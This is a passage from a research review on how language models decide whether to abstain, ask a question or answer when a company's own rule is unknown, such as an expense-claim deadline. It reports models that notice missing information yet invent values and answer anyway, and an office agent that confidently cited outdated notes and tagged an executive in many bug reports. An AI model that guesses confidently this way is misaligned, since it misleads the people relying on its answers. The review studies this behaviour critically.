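All ten models were already old when the paper appeared in May 2026, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current assistants. In the first setting, the models were also instructed to answer directly, which may have discouraged them from asking questions. In the second, they were instructed to look for ambiguity, a hint that an employee asking about an expense claim doesn't give.

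### Doubt about an answer and doubt about a question

Many methods for deciding when a model should abstain use its confidence in its answer, usually calculated from the probabilities it assigns to the words it produces. Low confidence can mean that the model doesn't know the answer, but confidence is a much poorer guide to whether the question can be answered at all.

The capital of a small country is a fact that doesn't depend on who is asking, but a model may still be unsure which of two cities it is. If asked how long an employee has to file an expense claim, the same model may produce "30 days" with high probability because that figure is common in its training text, even though the actual limit depends on the asker's firm.

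Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, compared confidence with two other sources of information. One was the model's response when asked, for example, whether it could answer the question correctly. The other was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the question. Wagner trained the probe on questions labelled as answerable or not, then tested it on new ones. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't express when asked, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes an answer.

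Wagner scored each method by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen problem question as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The tests used five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. SelfAware mixes ordinary factual questions with questions that have no definite answer, many of them philosophical. CREPE contains Reddit questions, some of which have false presuppositions. The ranges below cover all five models.

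| Source of information | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | Not reported | 0.43–0.67 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.78 |
| Wording of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |

The probe's near-perfect score on SelfAware is misleading. The classifier in the last row used only the words of each question and nothing from inside a model, yet it reached 0.87 because philosophical questions use different vocabulary from factual ones. In CREPE, both groups of questions come from the same forum, so wording distinguishes them much less well. The probe's score there falls to between 0.69 and 0.78, which is still better than any of the models' own assessments. The models therefore contained some information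 about false presuppositions that they did not express, but far less than the SelfAware result implies.

Wagner also divided the SelfAware questions into three groups: answerable ones the model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. For the small model Gemma 2 2B, average confidence on a standardized scale was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. Confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones, but not wrong answers from unanswerable questions. The probe's averages for the same groups were 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90, so it identified unanswerable questions, but its scores hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

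An assistant needs both signals. With Llama 3.1 8B, a rule that required both to clear a threshold let through 12 of 16 correct answers (75%), while a rule based on confidence alone let through 5 (31%) under the same limits on errors. Because the comparison includes only 16 correct answers, the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

Confidence did work well in one test, where Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B factual questions about real and invented countries. The model's confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was lower for the unfamiliar names. A name like "Harbor review" might also lower confidence, but there is less reason to expect this for the expense question, which contains only ordinary words. Wagner did not test questions about private organizations, and larger models may assess themselves better than the ones tested.

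### Reasoning that finds the gap and carries on

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to notice missing information and lets researchers look for signs that they noticed. But the first large study of abstention in these models found that training them to reason had made them worse at abstaining.

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench in 2025 from a shortlist of 82 datasets. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The researchers created some of them by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. A model passed if it avoided a definite answer, for example by saying "I don't know", stating a caveat or asking for details. An AI judge graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

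The models tested, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Scores ranged from near-perfect on a set of questions nobody can answer to near zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. One persistent weakness was underspecified context, the category closest to a missing company policy. Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters were hardly better at abstaining than the version with 8 billion.

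To find where the weakness came from, the researchers tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. In the early stages, the model imitates example responses and then learns from preferences between responses. These stages improved abstention in most situations, but when the context was underspecified, abstention dropped sharply during the imitation stage, possibly because the examples included few questions of that type. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, then reduced abstention.

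Reasoning training had a similar effect. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. This drop appeared even in maths and science, the subjects their training had emphasized. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems but left its abstention unchanged or worse.

Uncertainty often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. But when the researchers counted doubts in the reasoning as abstention, they also got more false alarms on answerable questions, especially from s1.1, which its developers had trained to interrupt itself with "Wait". Doubt in the reasoning therefore does not always mean that information is missing.

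Newer models show the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested six model families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, on a sample from AbstentionBench and on maths problems with a missing quantity. Reasoning training again widened the gap between answering well and abstaining well, even though the instructions warned the reasoning models that information might be missing. These models typically identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway.

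The study also tested people on a few of the questions. The 83 participants whose data were kept recognized unanswerable questions more reliably than the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. They had seen examples first and had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", so their task was easier than noticing a gap unprompted.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how much of the failure comes from not noticing missing information and how much from noticing it but answering anyway. They used maths problems with missing premises and four parts of AbstentionBench. An AI judge read each model's reasoning to see whether it noted the missing information, and the researchers separately checked whether the model abstained in its final answer.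 They also tried instructing models to check first that all the necessary information was present and to say so if it wasn't.

The table divides the questions with missing information into three outcomes. The middle column shows how often a model noted the gap but did not abstain, calculated as the share of gaps it noted minus the share on which it abstained. The subtraction works because the model had noted the gap in all 200 abstentions checked by hand.

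| Model | Did not note the gap | Noted it and answered anyway | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, told to check first | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 14B | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 14B, told to check first | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% |

Without the instruction, Qwen3 missed the gap in nearly half of the questions and detected it but answered anyway in nearly a third. Most failures were missed gaps, although striking examples of the second failure, like the "FZ" email, can make it seem more common.

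### Why tests reward guessing

One explanation for why models answer despite noticing missing information is that developers train and select them with tests that reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them OpenAI researchers, compare a language model to a student taking an exam that deducts nothing for wrong answers. The student should always guess rather than leave a question blank.

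Suppose an assistant estimates a 40% chance that a company's deadline for submitting expenses is 30 days. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, "30 days" earns 0.4 points on average, while "I don't know" and "Which company is this?" both earn nothing. A guess never scores lower than abstaining on such a test, and it scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of being right.

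Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. They argue that adding a few specialized tests of honesty would change little as long as the best-known tests still reward guessing.

Their proposed remedy is to put a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions of existing tests. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that has probability *p* of being right then expects to earn:

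*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the 30-day guess scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, and the assistant would score higher by admitting that it doesn't know.

The argument has to be extended somewhat to cover a company's private rules. The paper's formal definition of an error counts only mistakes that someone could identify from the prompt and response alone. It excludes cases that depend on hidden context, such as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. The answer "30 days" is one of these excluded cases, because only a policy outside the conversation makes it wrong.

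The incentive to guess may be even stronger for such questions than the paper suggests. A benchmark needs an answer key, and a question about an unnamed firm's deadline has no correct answer. Test designers would probably drop the question or use the typical deadline as the key. If they used the typical deadline, a model would get full marks for giving it and would fail for asking to see the policy.

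Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test graded only right or wrong still rewards guessing when a search doesn't find the answer.

Human ratings may also push models toward answering. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training on their preferences passes this bias on to the model. The Tülu results fit this only partly, since training on preferences tended to improve abstention in most situations. They fit the argument about right-or-wrong grading better, because abstention fell once training rewarded verifiably correct answers. This evidence is still indirect, and the OpenAI paper analyzes how tests are scored without reporting an experiment in which new scoring changed a model's behavior.

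### Whether the signal is strong enough to act on

The rival explanation is that models answer because their signal that something is missing is too weak or unreliable to act on. Giving a model permission to abstain can help distinguish the two explanations. If the model already detects which questions have gaps and answers them only because of its incentives, permission should make it abstain on many more of those questions and on few sound ones. If the signal is weak, the model will also abstain more often on sound questions.

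For problems with a deleted premise, the results support the incentive explanation. The instruction in the study by Gu and colleagues nearly tripled DeepSeek's abstention rate, and about two-thirds of the increase came from cases where the model would previously have noted the gap but answered anyway. The instruction had only a small effect on complete problems. Both models still answered about 99% of them, though their accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

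Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found much the same in a follow-up with smaller Qwen3 models. One problem asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gives the rate only for the minutes after the sixteenth. Qwen3 4B typically noticed the missing rate, invented one and calculated an exact price. A two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain raised the model's rate of correct abstention from 47% to 75% across maths, history and science questions, and the model wrongly abstained on only 0.6% of the answerable ones. After brief training, the model answered despite noticing a gap nearly ten times less often. A probe detected missing premises about as well as before, which suggests that the model already had this information and the training changed how it used it.

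The same kind of permission works badly for false presuppositions. Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Before this instruction, the model challenged none of the false premises in the CREPE questions. Afterward, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound ones. Qwen 2.5 7B did no better than chance, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones. The instruction made the models more likely to object without making them better at distinguishing false premises from sound ones, much as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

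When Wagner used the probe to choose which questions would get the instruction, Llama challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. It caught fewer false premises, but its objections were much more accurate. This is good evidence that detection was the weak point, since the instruction had not changed.

The difference probably comes from how visible the gap is. A missing phone rate stops the calculation, so the model runs into the gap while solving the problem. A question with a false presupposition reads as complete, and only knowledge of the subject reveals the flaw. Similarly, *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of models that interpret video, found that models abstained much more readily when a wall or tunnel hid the outcome than when the clip ended too soon. They were also less likely to abstain on yes-or-no questions, which they tended to treat as requests for a fact.

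Some questions about a firm's rules make it obvious that information is missing, and others don't. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the email didn't explain "FZ". Nothing seems to be missing from the expense question, because "30 days" reads as a complete answer.

A very familiar answer can also keep a model from considering alternatives. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?" GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all answered "Quasimodo", from Victor Hugo's novel, although the user might have meant a real bell ringer. The researchers attribute this to how often the cathedral and the novel appear together in training text, and they suggest that asking from a historical angle can bring up real people. Quasimodo is a reasonable guess at what most users mean, but a familiar answer could dominate in the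 same way when it is a less reasonable guess, such as thirty days for one firm's deadline.

The two explanations also overlap. Training that rewards only final answers gives a model no reason to look for gaps, so it could lead the model to miss gaps as well as to notice them and answer anyway. Qwen3 also noted more of the gaps when instructed to check first, so it had been missing some that it could find.

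None of these experiments used questions about a private organization, so the balance between the two explanations is unknown for such questions. If the visibility of the gap matters as much as it seems to, permission to ask would help more with an email about "FZ" than with the expense claim. When a question uses ordinary words, a model that can't tell whether the answer depends on the firm would have to either keep guessing or *over-ask*, which means asking for information when it could already answer.

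## Checking whether the visible material settles the question

Suppose an assistant recognizes that the expense question depends on the firm's own rule, and its search of the firm's documents returns three passages. A policy from 2022 allows 14 days, this year's policy allows 10, and a page for contractors allows 5. All three concern expense claims at the right firm, but only one governs the employee who is asking. The assistant has to check whether the search returned a rule that is still in force and covers this employee.

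### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual definition of having enough information to answer a question. The visible material is *sufficient context* for a question if and only if it contains information that makes some answer to the question plausible. An assistant could in principle apply this test during a conversation, because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

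Joren and colleagues discuss a kind of ambiguous question that often comes up with local rules. In their example, the question is "What sport does Mia play?" and the material describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. The context is sufficient because it contains the answer for whichever Mia the user means. Similarly, the contractor page lets the assistant give both answers, 10 days for employees and 5 for contractors.

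If the question is "What country does Ali live in?" and the material contains only "Ali lives in Paris", the context is insufficient, because this could be Paris, France, or Paris, Texas. A mention of Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille would settle it. Similarly, if the assistant sees two undated expense policies, one with 14 days and one with 10, it can't tell which applies until it learns which is newer.

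Under this definition, context can count as sufficient even when the plausible answer it supports is false, which matters for local rules. If the search had found only the outdated 2022 policy, the context would count as sufficient and the answer would be 14 days. An assistant that sees both policies gets a warning, because contradictory material counts as insufficient.

Joren and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether a context was sufficient to answer a question, and it matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. They then gave models public-knowledge questions with and without retrieved passages. The passages improved accuracy overall but made the models abstain less often, much as passages lowered the ask rate in Su and Cardie's tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's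 fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

Models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, mostly because they knew the answer from training. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against always abstaining when context is insufficient. This is sensible for public facts, but insufficient context is a much stronger reason to abstain when the fact is private, such as the firm's 10-day limit.

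Models can also make the opposite mistake and decline questions they could have answered from training. In tests of *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, two Qwen models received five retrieved abstracts that sometimes didn't include the relevant one. When the value they needed was missing, the models declined instead of trying to answer from training, and they scored about 0.2 lower with the abstracts than with no documents. Declining would have been right if the question had been about a private deadline, so a model needs to determine whether a question depends on local rules before it can decide what a missing passage means.

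Sufficiency can also be a matter of degree. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained four models so that their confidence before answering matched how often they answered correctly from the available evidence. On medical diagnosis and multi-step questions, this cut the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) by up to 60%.

### When the needed passage is missing

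Searches often return documents that are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has 983 test cases built from questions that people had asked systems in use at companies in fields such as energy, law and finance. In 227 of the cases, the documents were on topic but didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the correct response was to refuse.

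Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 13 models, refusing in 42.7% of these cases, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct refused in 6.6%. In another 309 cases the documents contradicted one another, and no model recognized more than 44.3% of the contradictions. Stronger models have since replaced most of those tested, so current rates may be higher.

Some cases included explicit instructions for such situations, for example to write "Data Unavailable" instead of estimating. With these instructions, all 13 models recognized more contradictions, but only two refused significantly more often when information was missing. Miao and colleagues suggest that a model can find a contradiction in the text itself, whereas to notice a gap it must separate what the documents contain from what it already believes. This fits earlier evidence that models act more readily on gaps they run into than on gaps they have to infer.

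In a much smaller study, *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) found that one instruction nearly eliminated unsupported claims. Mohammadi gave two models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score a university requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough, when the material covers only the first two. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. When a sentence in the prompt told the models to answer only from the material and to point out any part it didn't cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

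The two studies are hard to fully reconcile. Mohammadi used a single instruction with a short text, while the instructions in EnterpriseRAG competed with others about tone, format and citation. Even the best model followed every instruction in only 26.8% of the EnterpriseRAG cases that included irrelevant documents. Miao and colleagues also used different questions with the instruction than without it, so the questions may account for some of the result. Mohammadi tested only five scenarios, all written by one person. An operator could reasonably add the sentence but shouldn't assume it will work as well in a long list of instructions.

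The models Mohammadi tested still made a less visible error: they stated the material more strongly than its wording allowed. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". A stronger model graded the responses and found unsupported additions of this sort in 17% of the covered parts for Claude and 19% for Llama, even with the added instruction. Workplace policies often contain words like "normally" and "unless", and an employee with a late claim may depend on the exception that the assistant dropped.

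### Whether the document is current

Retrieval systems usually rank passages by how closely their meaning matches the question, and a newer rule may match less closely than the one it replaced. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a software library, is still unpatched. The original report of the flaw matches the question's wording, but the note announcing the fix refers to a release and a version number, and it ranked 420th in a collection of 2,300 documents. An assistant that reads only the top results would report that the flaw is still unpatched.

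The same could happen with the expense policy. If the finance department shortened the deadline in a notice titled "Changes to year-end procedures", a search for "expense claim deadline" might return the old policy and miss the notice.

An outdated document often contains no sign that it is outdated. RFC 6312, a 2011 technical document about moving mobile networks to a newer internet protocol, still reads like a complete answer to a question on that subject, and only a record of amendments shows that RFC 6342 later replaced it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses this example in a test where a model checks whether a cited document was valid on a given date. The model can look up the amendment record, and it has separate verdicts for a superseded document, one that didn't yet exist on that date, and one that doesn't address the question. A workplace assistant could use the same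 distinctions, because each problem calls for a different next search.

A model can also stick to an outdated rule even when its prompt includes the relevant document. In an example from *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered from memory that a 1969 customs act was the legal basis for making rules in May 2024, although a 2023 act had replaced it. The model gave the same wrong answer when its prompt included the document that should have corrected it.

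Telling a model to be careful helps less when a passage is wrong than when it is missing. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), Mohammadi replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and told small models to abstain if the context was misleading. Mohammadi reports that the instruction worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. An assistant reading a superseded policy is in nearly the same position, because an outdated figure such as "14 days" is specific and on topic but wrong.

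Evidence that a policy is still in force therefore usually has to come from outside the passage, such as from a date, a version number or a register of current policies. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes two systems that keep such records. VersionRAG stores every update, so a user can query a particular version, and MemStrata marks an old value as invalid when a newer one replaces it. The paper also points out that checking where a document came from can't catch a revoked policy, since the organization did write it.

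### Whether the rule covers the case

A genuine, current rule may not be the one that applies. In Britain, for example, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes national guidelines, but hospitals also write their own. *Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors mainly use the local ones. The local guidelines broadly follow NICE but can differ on which antibiotic to try first for a urinary infection, because bacteria in different areas resist different drugs. They also list whom to call at that hospital, which a national guideline can't do.

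When a doctor asks which antibiotic to prescribe, the national guideline is on topic, authoritative and probably familiar to the model from training. It would meet the definition of sufficient context, but it could give the wrong answer for the doctor's hospital. The assistant needs to know where the doctor works and whether that hospital has its own guideline.

Ive and colleagues avoided the choice between local and national guidelines by giving their chatbot only those from University College London Hospitals. The chatbot, based on Llama 3.1 8B, returned lines from the guidelines instead of writing its own answers. On a set of fixed questions it found every relevant line, although on average only 43% of the lines it returned were relevant. Seven doctors also rated its answers and found two with major omissions. The doctors took 90 seconds on average to look up three answers themselves and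 34 seconds with the chatbot. These results cover only how well the chatbot finds a passage once someone has chosen the right guideline, so they don't show whether a model could make that choice.

Two rules in the same organization may also seem to conflict when one is an exception to the other. *Policy Central* (2026), a study of police policies, includes a test for whether obeying one passage would put someone in breach of the other in the same situation. If one rule requires officers to report a use of force within 24 hours and another allows 72, and neither is written as an exception, the rules conflict. By this test, the contractor page doesn't conflict with the employees' 10-day limit, because no claim falls under both. The assistant can choose between the contractor and employee rules by learning who is asking. For the use-of-force rules, it should show both and suggest asking whoever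 is responsible for the policy.

### Hidden facts in company records

Sometimes the model can see the official record, and the record is current and about the right customer, but the correct answer still depends on something recorded elsewhere. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find such facts. An agent here is a language model with a program that lets it search a company's systems.

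The researchers generated a fictional financial-technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. Agents searched the data through simulated business software, including Salesforce for sales records, Zendesk for support tickets and Gong for recorded calls. Code created the data and computed the correct answers, so no language model could introduce errors into either.

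One question asks what service credit a customer, Dovewood Analytics, is "actually owed" on its current contract. A service credit is a discount for service that fell short of what the contract promised. The answer takes four steps:

1. The contract in Salesforce runs from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024. Its service-credit field contains 0.
2. On a call on 22 August 2024, the salesperson responsible for the account promises five percentage points for every calendar month of the term in which the customer opened an urgent ticket, up to 15. The credit runs from the first such month. The salesperson adds that this is not in the contract paperwork yet.
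3. Zendesk has four urgent tickets from the customer, dated 6 December 2023 and 1 March, 31 May and 18 September 2024. They fall in four different months, and 4 × 5 = 20, so the cap reduces the credit to 15%.
4. The credit starts in December 2023 and continues through September 2024, when the contract ends. That is ten months.

The correct answer is therefore 15% for ten months, starting in December 2023. An agent that stopped at the contract would have said the customer was owed nothing, and could have cited an official record as support.

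The benchmark treats the promise as binding, but a real company might dispute that because a salesperson may not have the authority to grant a credit. A careful assistant would report the calculation and mention that the contract shows no credit and that the promise was only spoken.

Gruenbaum and colleagues tested six models in each of two programs, one that let the model run code and one that didn't. Each of the 12 resulting agents tried eight questions three times, for 24 runs per agent. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 18 correct runs without code and 15 with it. GPT-6 Astra got 13 and 12, and no other model got more than 6.

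Calculation was not the main obstacle. When they could run code, four of the models correctly answered between 22 and 25 of 27 other questions whose rules were all written down. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 25 of these correctly, but got only 6 of its 24 runs right on the questions with hidden facts.

The table shows how the 12 agents did on each question, out of 36 runs.

| Question | What reveals the answer | Correct runs |
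|---|---|---|
| Which contact has left the customer? | A remark on a call | 21 |
| Why did a customer drop a purchase? | A remark on a call | 13 |
| What service credit does the company owe? | A remark on a call | 10 |
| What was a lost deal waiting for? | A remark on a call | 10 |
| How much does a salesperson expect to sell? | Rules that the agent must work out from an old report | 12 |
| Which of two recorded deal amounts counts? | A field naming the system the company relies on | 7 |
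| Which renewal offer did a customer sign? | Only one offer was still valid on the signing date | 1 |
| Who has the most open planned work? | One of two project lists had stopped changing | 0 |

The last two questions most resemble the problem of the three expense policies, because several records look right and nothing shows which one to use. The agents answered these questions correctly in 1 of 72 runs. The abstract gives the total as 84, but the results give 72, which matches 12 agents attempting each of the two questions three times. The one success came from GPT-5.6 Luna, which got nothing else right in that program, so it may have been luck.

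The four strongest agents, Fable 5.1 and Astra in both programs, never abstained on these two questions. They also searched less on them than on any other question, averaging 7 to 17 tool calls compared with 17 to 109 on the rest. Gruenbaum and colleagues think this is what would happen if an agent read the record mentioned in the question, found a plausible value and stopped.

The scoring counts an abstention as an error, on the grounds that the data contain an answer to every question. Like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize, it therefore gives an agent no credit for reporting that it can't determine which offer the customer signed.

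There are other reasons to be cautious about the test. The researchers work at Eon, which makes Era by Eon. They ran the agents on only one generated company and did not measure how well people would do. The decisive remarks come at the end of otherwise unrelated calls, which may make them harder or easier to find than a real promise.

### Written stores of business definitions

Gruenbaum and colleagues describe the missing knowledge as a handful of facts that an employee learns in the first weeks, and they propose writing it down for agents. Many companies already do something similar for their figures with a *semantic layer*, a written store of approved business definitions. It gives, for example, each metric's formula, the records to exclude and the ways people may break the metric down. Software can then detect some kinds of local dependence by looking a term up, without relying on a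 model to notice that a familiar word has a local meaning.

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) introduces QueryProof, an agent built on this principle. It matches phrases in a question against the layer and prefers the longest match. "Gross revenue" matches one metric, so the agent can proceed. "Revenue" alone matches two, so the agent asks which one the user means unless the rest of the question settles it. The agent abstains if a concept matches no metric, category or column, or if the question concerns a period outside the data. A language model interprets phrases and writes the database query, but fixed rules determine whether the agent answers.

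Lee also let the model, which has 7 billion parameters, choose between two matching metrics. This avoided a few unnecessary clarifying questions but produced four times as many wrong answers to ambiguous questions. Lee attributes the wrong answers to the tendency of a model this size to make a choice whenever it is asked to.

QueryProof responded correctly to 54% of 80 test questions, compared with 30% for a 32-billion-parameter model without access to the definitions or checks. It answered 24 questions that were answerable from the data and gave the correct number each time. But it also answered 13 questions when it should have asked or abstained, and abstained on 12 that it could have answered.

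The test doesn't show how well the "revenue" rule works, because none of the 80 questions involved a term with two definitions. The 16 ambiguous questions used terms that the layer leaves undefined, and QueryProof handled four correctly. Lee also found that five phrases in the agent's vocabulary could only have come from the test questions, and removed them before the test, but acknowledges that knowledge of the questions may have influenced the design. The rule is easy to inspect and makes sense, but there is little evidence that it is accurate.

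*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) uses definitions from a fictional chain of car dealers. For example, "service revenue" counts only closed repair orders from retail customers at active dealers, and only items that the dealer has posted to the accounts. GROUND gives a model these definitions and checks each query against them, sending violations back for correction. It can also reject a metric that the definitions don't cover, such as customer lifetime value.

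Pillai tested GROUND with Claude Opus 4.8 on 100 questions. GROUND returned the right values for 95% of the questions that called for a query. The same model got 50% right with the definitions but no checks, and 0% with only the database structure. Part of this gap arose because only GROUND received the rules about which dealers' data each user may see.

GROUND also handled 17 of the 18 questions (94%) that called for a refusal or clarification, while the model with just the database structure handled 16. The definitions clearly helped the model calculate the right figure, but the test gives little evidence that they helped it recognize when it shouldn't calculate one.

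The layer includes a list of terms that the model should refuse, so Pillai wrote a harder set of questions about undefined metrics that weren't on the list. Opus 4.8 made up a formula for "year-over-year change" in all three runs. GROUND's automatic checks on required filters and data access never failed with any of the four models tested, but recognizing an undefined metric still depended on the model's judgment. A company can't list every term it hasn't defined, so an assistant has to treat a missing definition as a reason to stop, even when the term has an obvious everyday meaning.

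Definitions also change, and a query that uses an outdated one can still return the right figure. Suppose a company used to subtract refunds from the total for the month it paid them and now subtracts them from the total for the month of the original sale. If the company paid no refunds in January and has not yet refunded any January sales, both definitions give the same January total. A query that follows the old definition would appear correct until a customer returned a January purchase in February.

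Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, had two small models write queries for old definitions and then tested the queries against revised ones. Of 48 such queries, 42 did not conform to the revised definition. The revisions did not cause all of these failures, since 34 of the queries had already been wrong under their original definitions. Of the 42, 15 still gave the right figure on the current data, so a correct figure today doesn't confirm that a query uses the right rule.

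An old definition is sometimes the right one, because a user may want last year's figure as the company reported it at the time. Zhu and colleagues count an answer under the old definition as correct if that is what the user asked for. An assistant may therefore need to find out which version the user wants as well as what the current definition is.

### Conventions that only behavior reveals

A model may be able to infer an unwritten convention from how people behave, as a new employee would. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested this with 38 invented group chats. In each, participants followed an unstated norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions with a single word, or responding to bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy. The model had to write the next message.

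Eight models followed the norm in an average of 33.2% of the chats with an ordinary prompt. The average rose to 46.1% when the prompt mentioned that the group might have a relevant pattern or norm. Most of the gain came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rose from 36.8% to 84.2%, and Claude Fable 5, which rose from 47.4% to 81.6%. GPT-5.5 hardly changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 dropped by 10.5 points. Gemini and Claude could evidently work out many of the norms but often didn't without a hint.

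The low scores with an ordinary prompt are partly due to the test's design. Winiarek and colleagues kept only chats where an assistant's default reply would break the norm, so the scores don't measure how often default replies break norms in real groups. A Gemini model also judged the answers and could have favored Gemini's. The norms mostly concern tone and style, and it may be harder to infer from past messages who really approves a discount.

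*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a field study at a large technology company, shows what can go wrong in daily work. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams that used Team Agent, an AI agent that had access to their chats, files and lists of software bugs. It could answer questions and also act without being asked. Some of the researchers had developed the agent, but others who had no part in its design conducted the interviews.

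According to Qadri and colleagues, the agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, authoritative and relevant. It cited old or speculative notes in discussions, "overconfidently talking about it like it's the law of the land", as one participant put it. It also mistook successive versions of a document for contradictions and left many comments about them, which took up part of a morning for several developers. The developers knew which version mattered because they had followed the work.

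In another team, the agent tagged a vice president in 16 separate bug reports. The vice president belonged to the team, but the agent had missed the convention that executives don't handle individual bugs. The interviews can't show how common such mistakes are, and the researchers deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent. Participants valued its help with summaries and administrative work. But access to the team's files and chats wasn't enough for the agent to determine which files people still relied on or who handled which work.

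## Choosing whether to look up, ask, answer conditionally or abstain

An assistant asked about expense claims may have no rule that is both current and clearly meant for the employee asking. It can then search, ask, answer conditionally, abstain or guess. The best choice depends on how likely a guess is to be right, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how much effort it takes to find out.

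### A calculation with illustrative numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show which quantities matter most. A right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer −2 and no answer 0. A wrong answer is worse than none because an employee who trusts it may miss the deadline, while one who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere.

Suppose 30 days is the correct limit at 40% of firms. Asking the employee for the policy carries a penalty of 0.1 for the interruption, and the employee can supply the policy 90% of the time. If the employee can't, the assistant abstains. Searching the firm's documents carries a penalty of 0.05 and finds the rule 70% of the time.

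| What the assistant does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the generic answer | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−2) | −0.80 |
| Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for the policy | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Searches, then asks if it finds nothing | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Does the same, but accepts a wrong document 10% of the time | 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) + 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.05 | 0.61 |

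If the generic answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected value is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2. It beats abstaining when *p* is above about 67%, but it beats asking only when *p* is above about 93%, and few local rules are uniform enough across firms for a generic answer to be that reliable.

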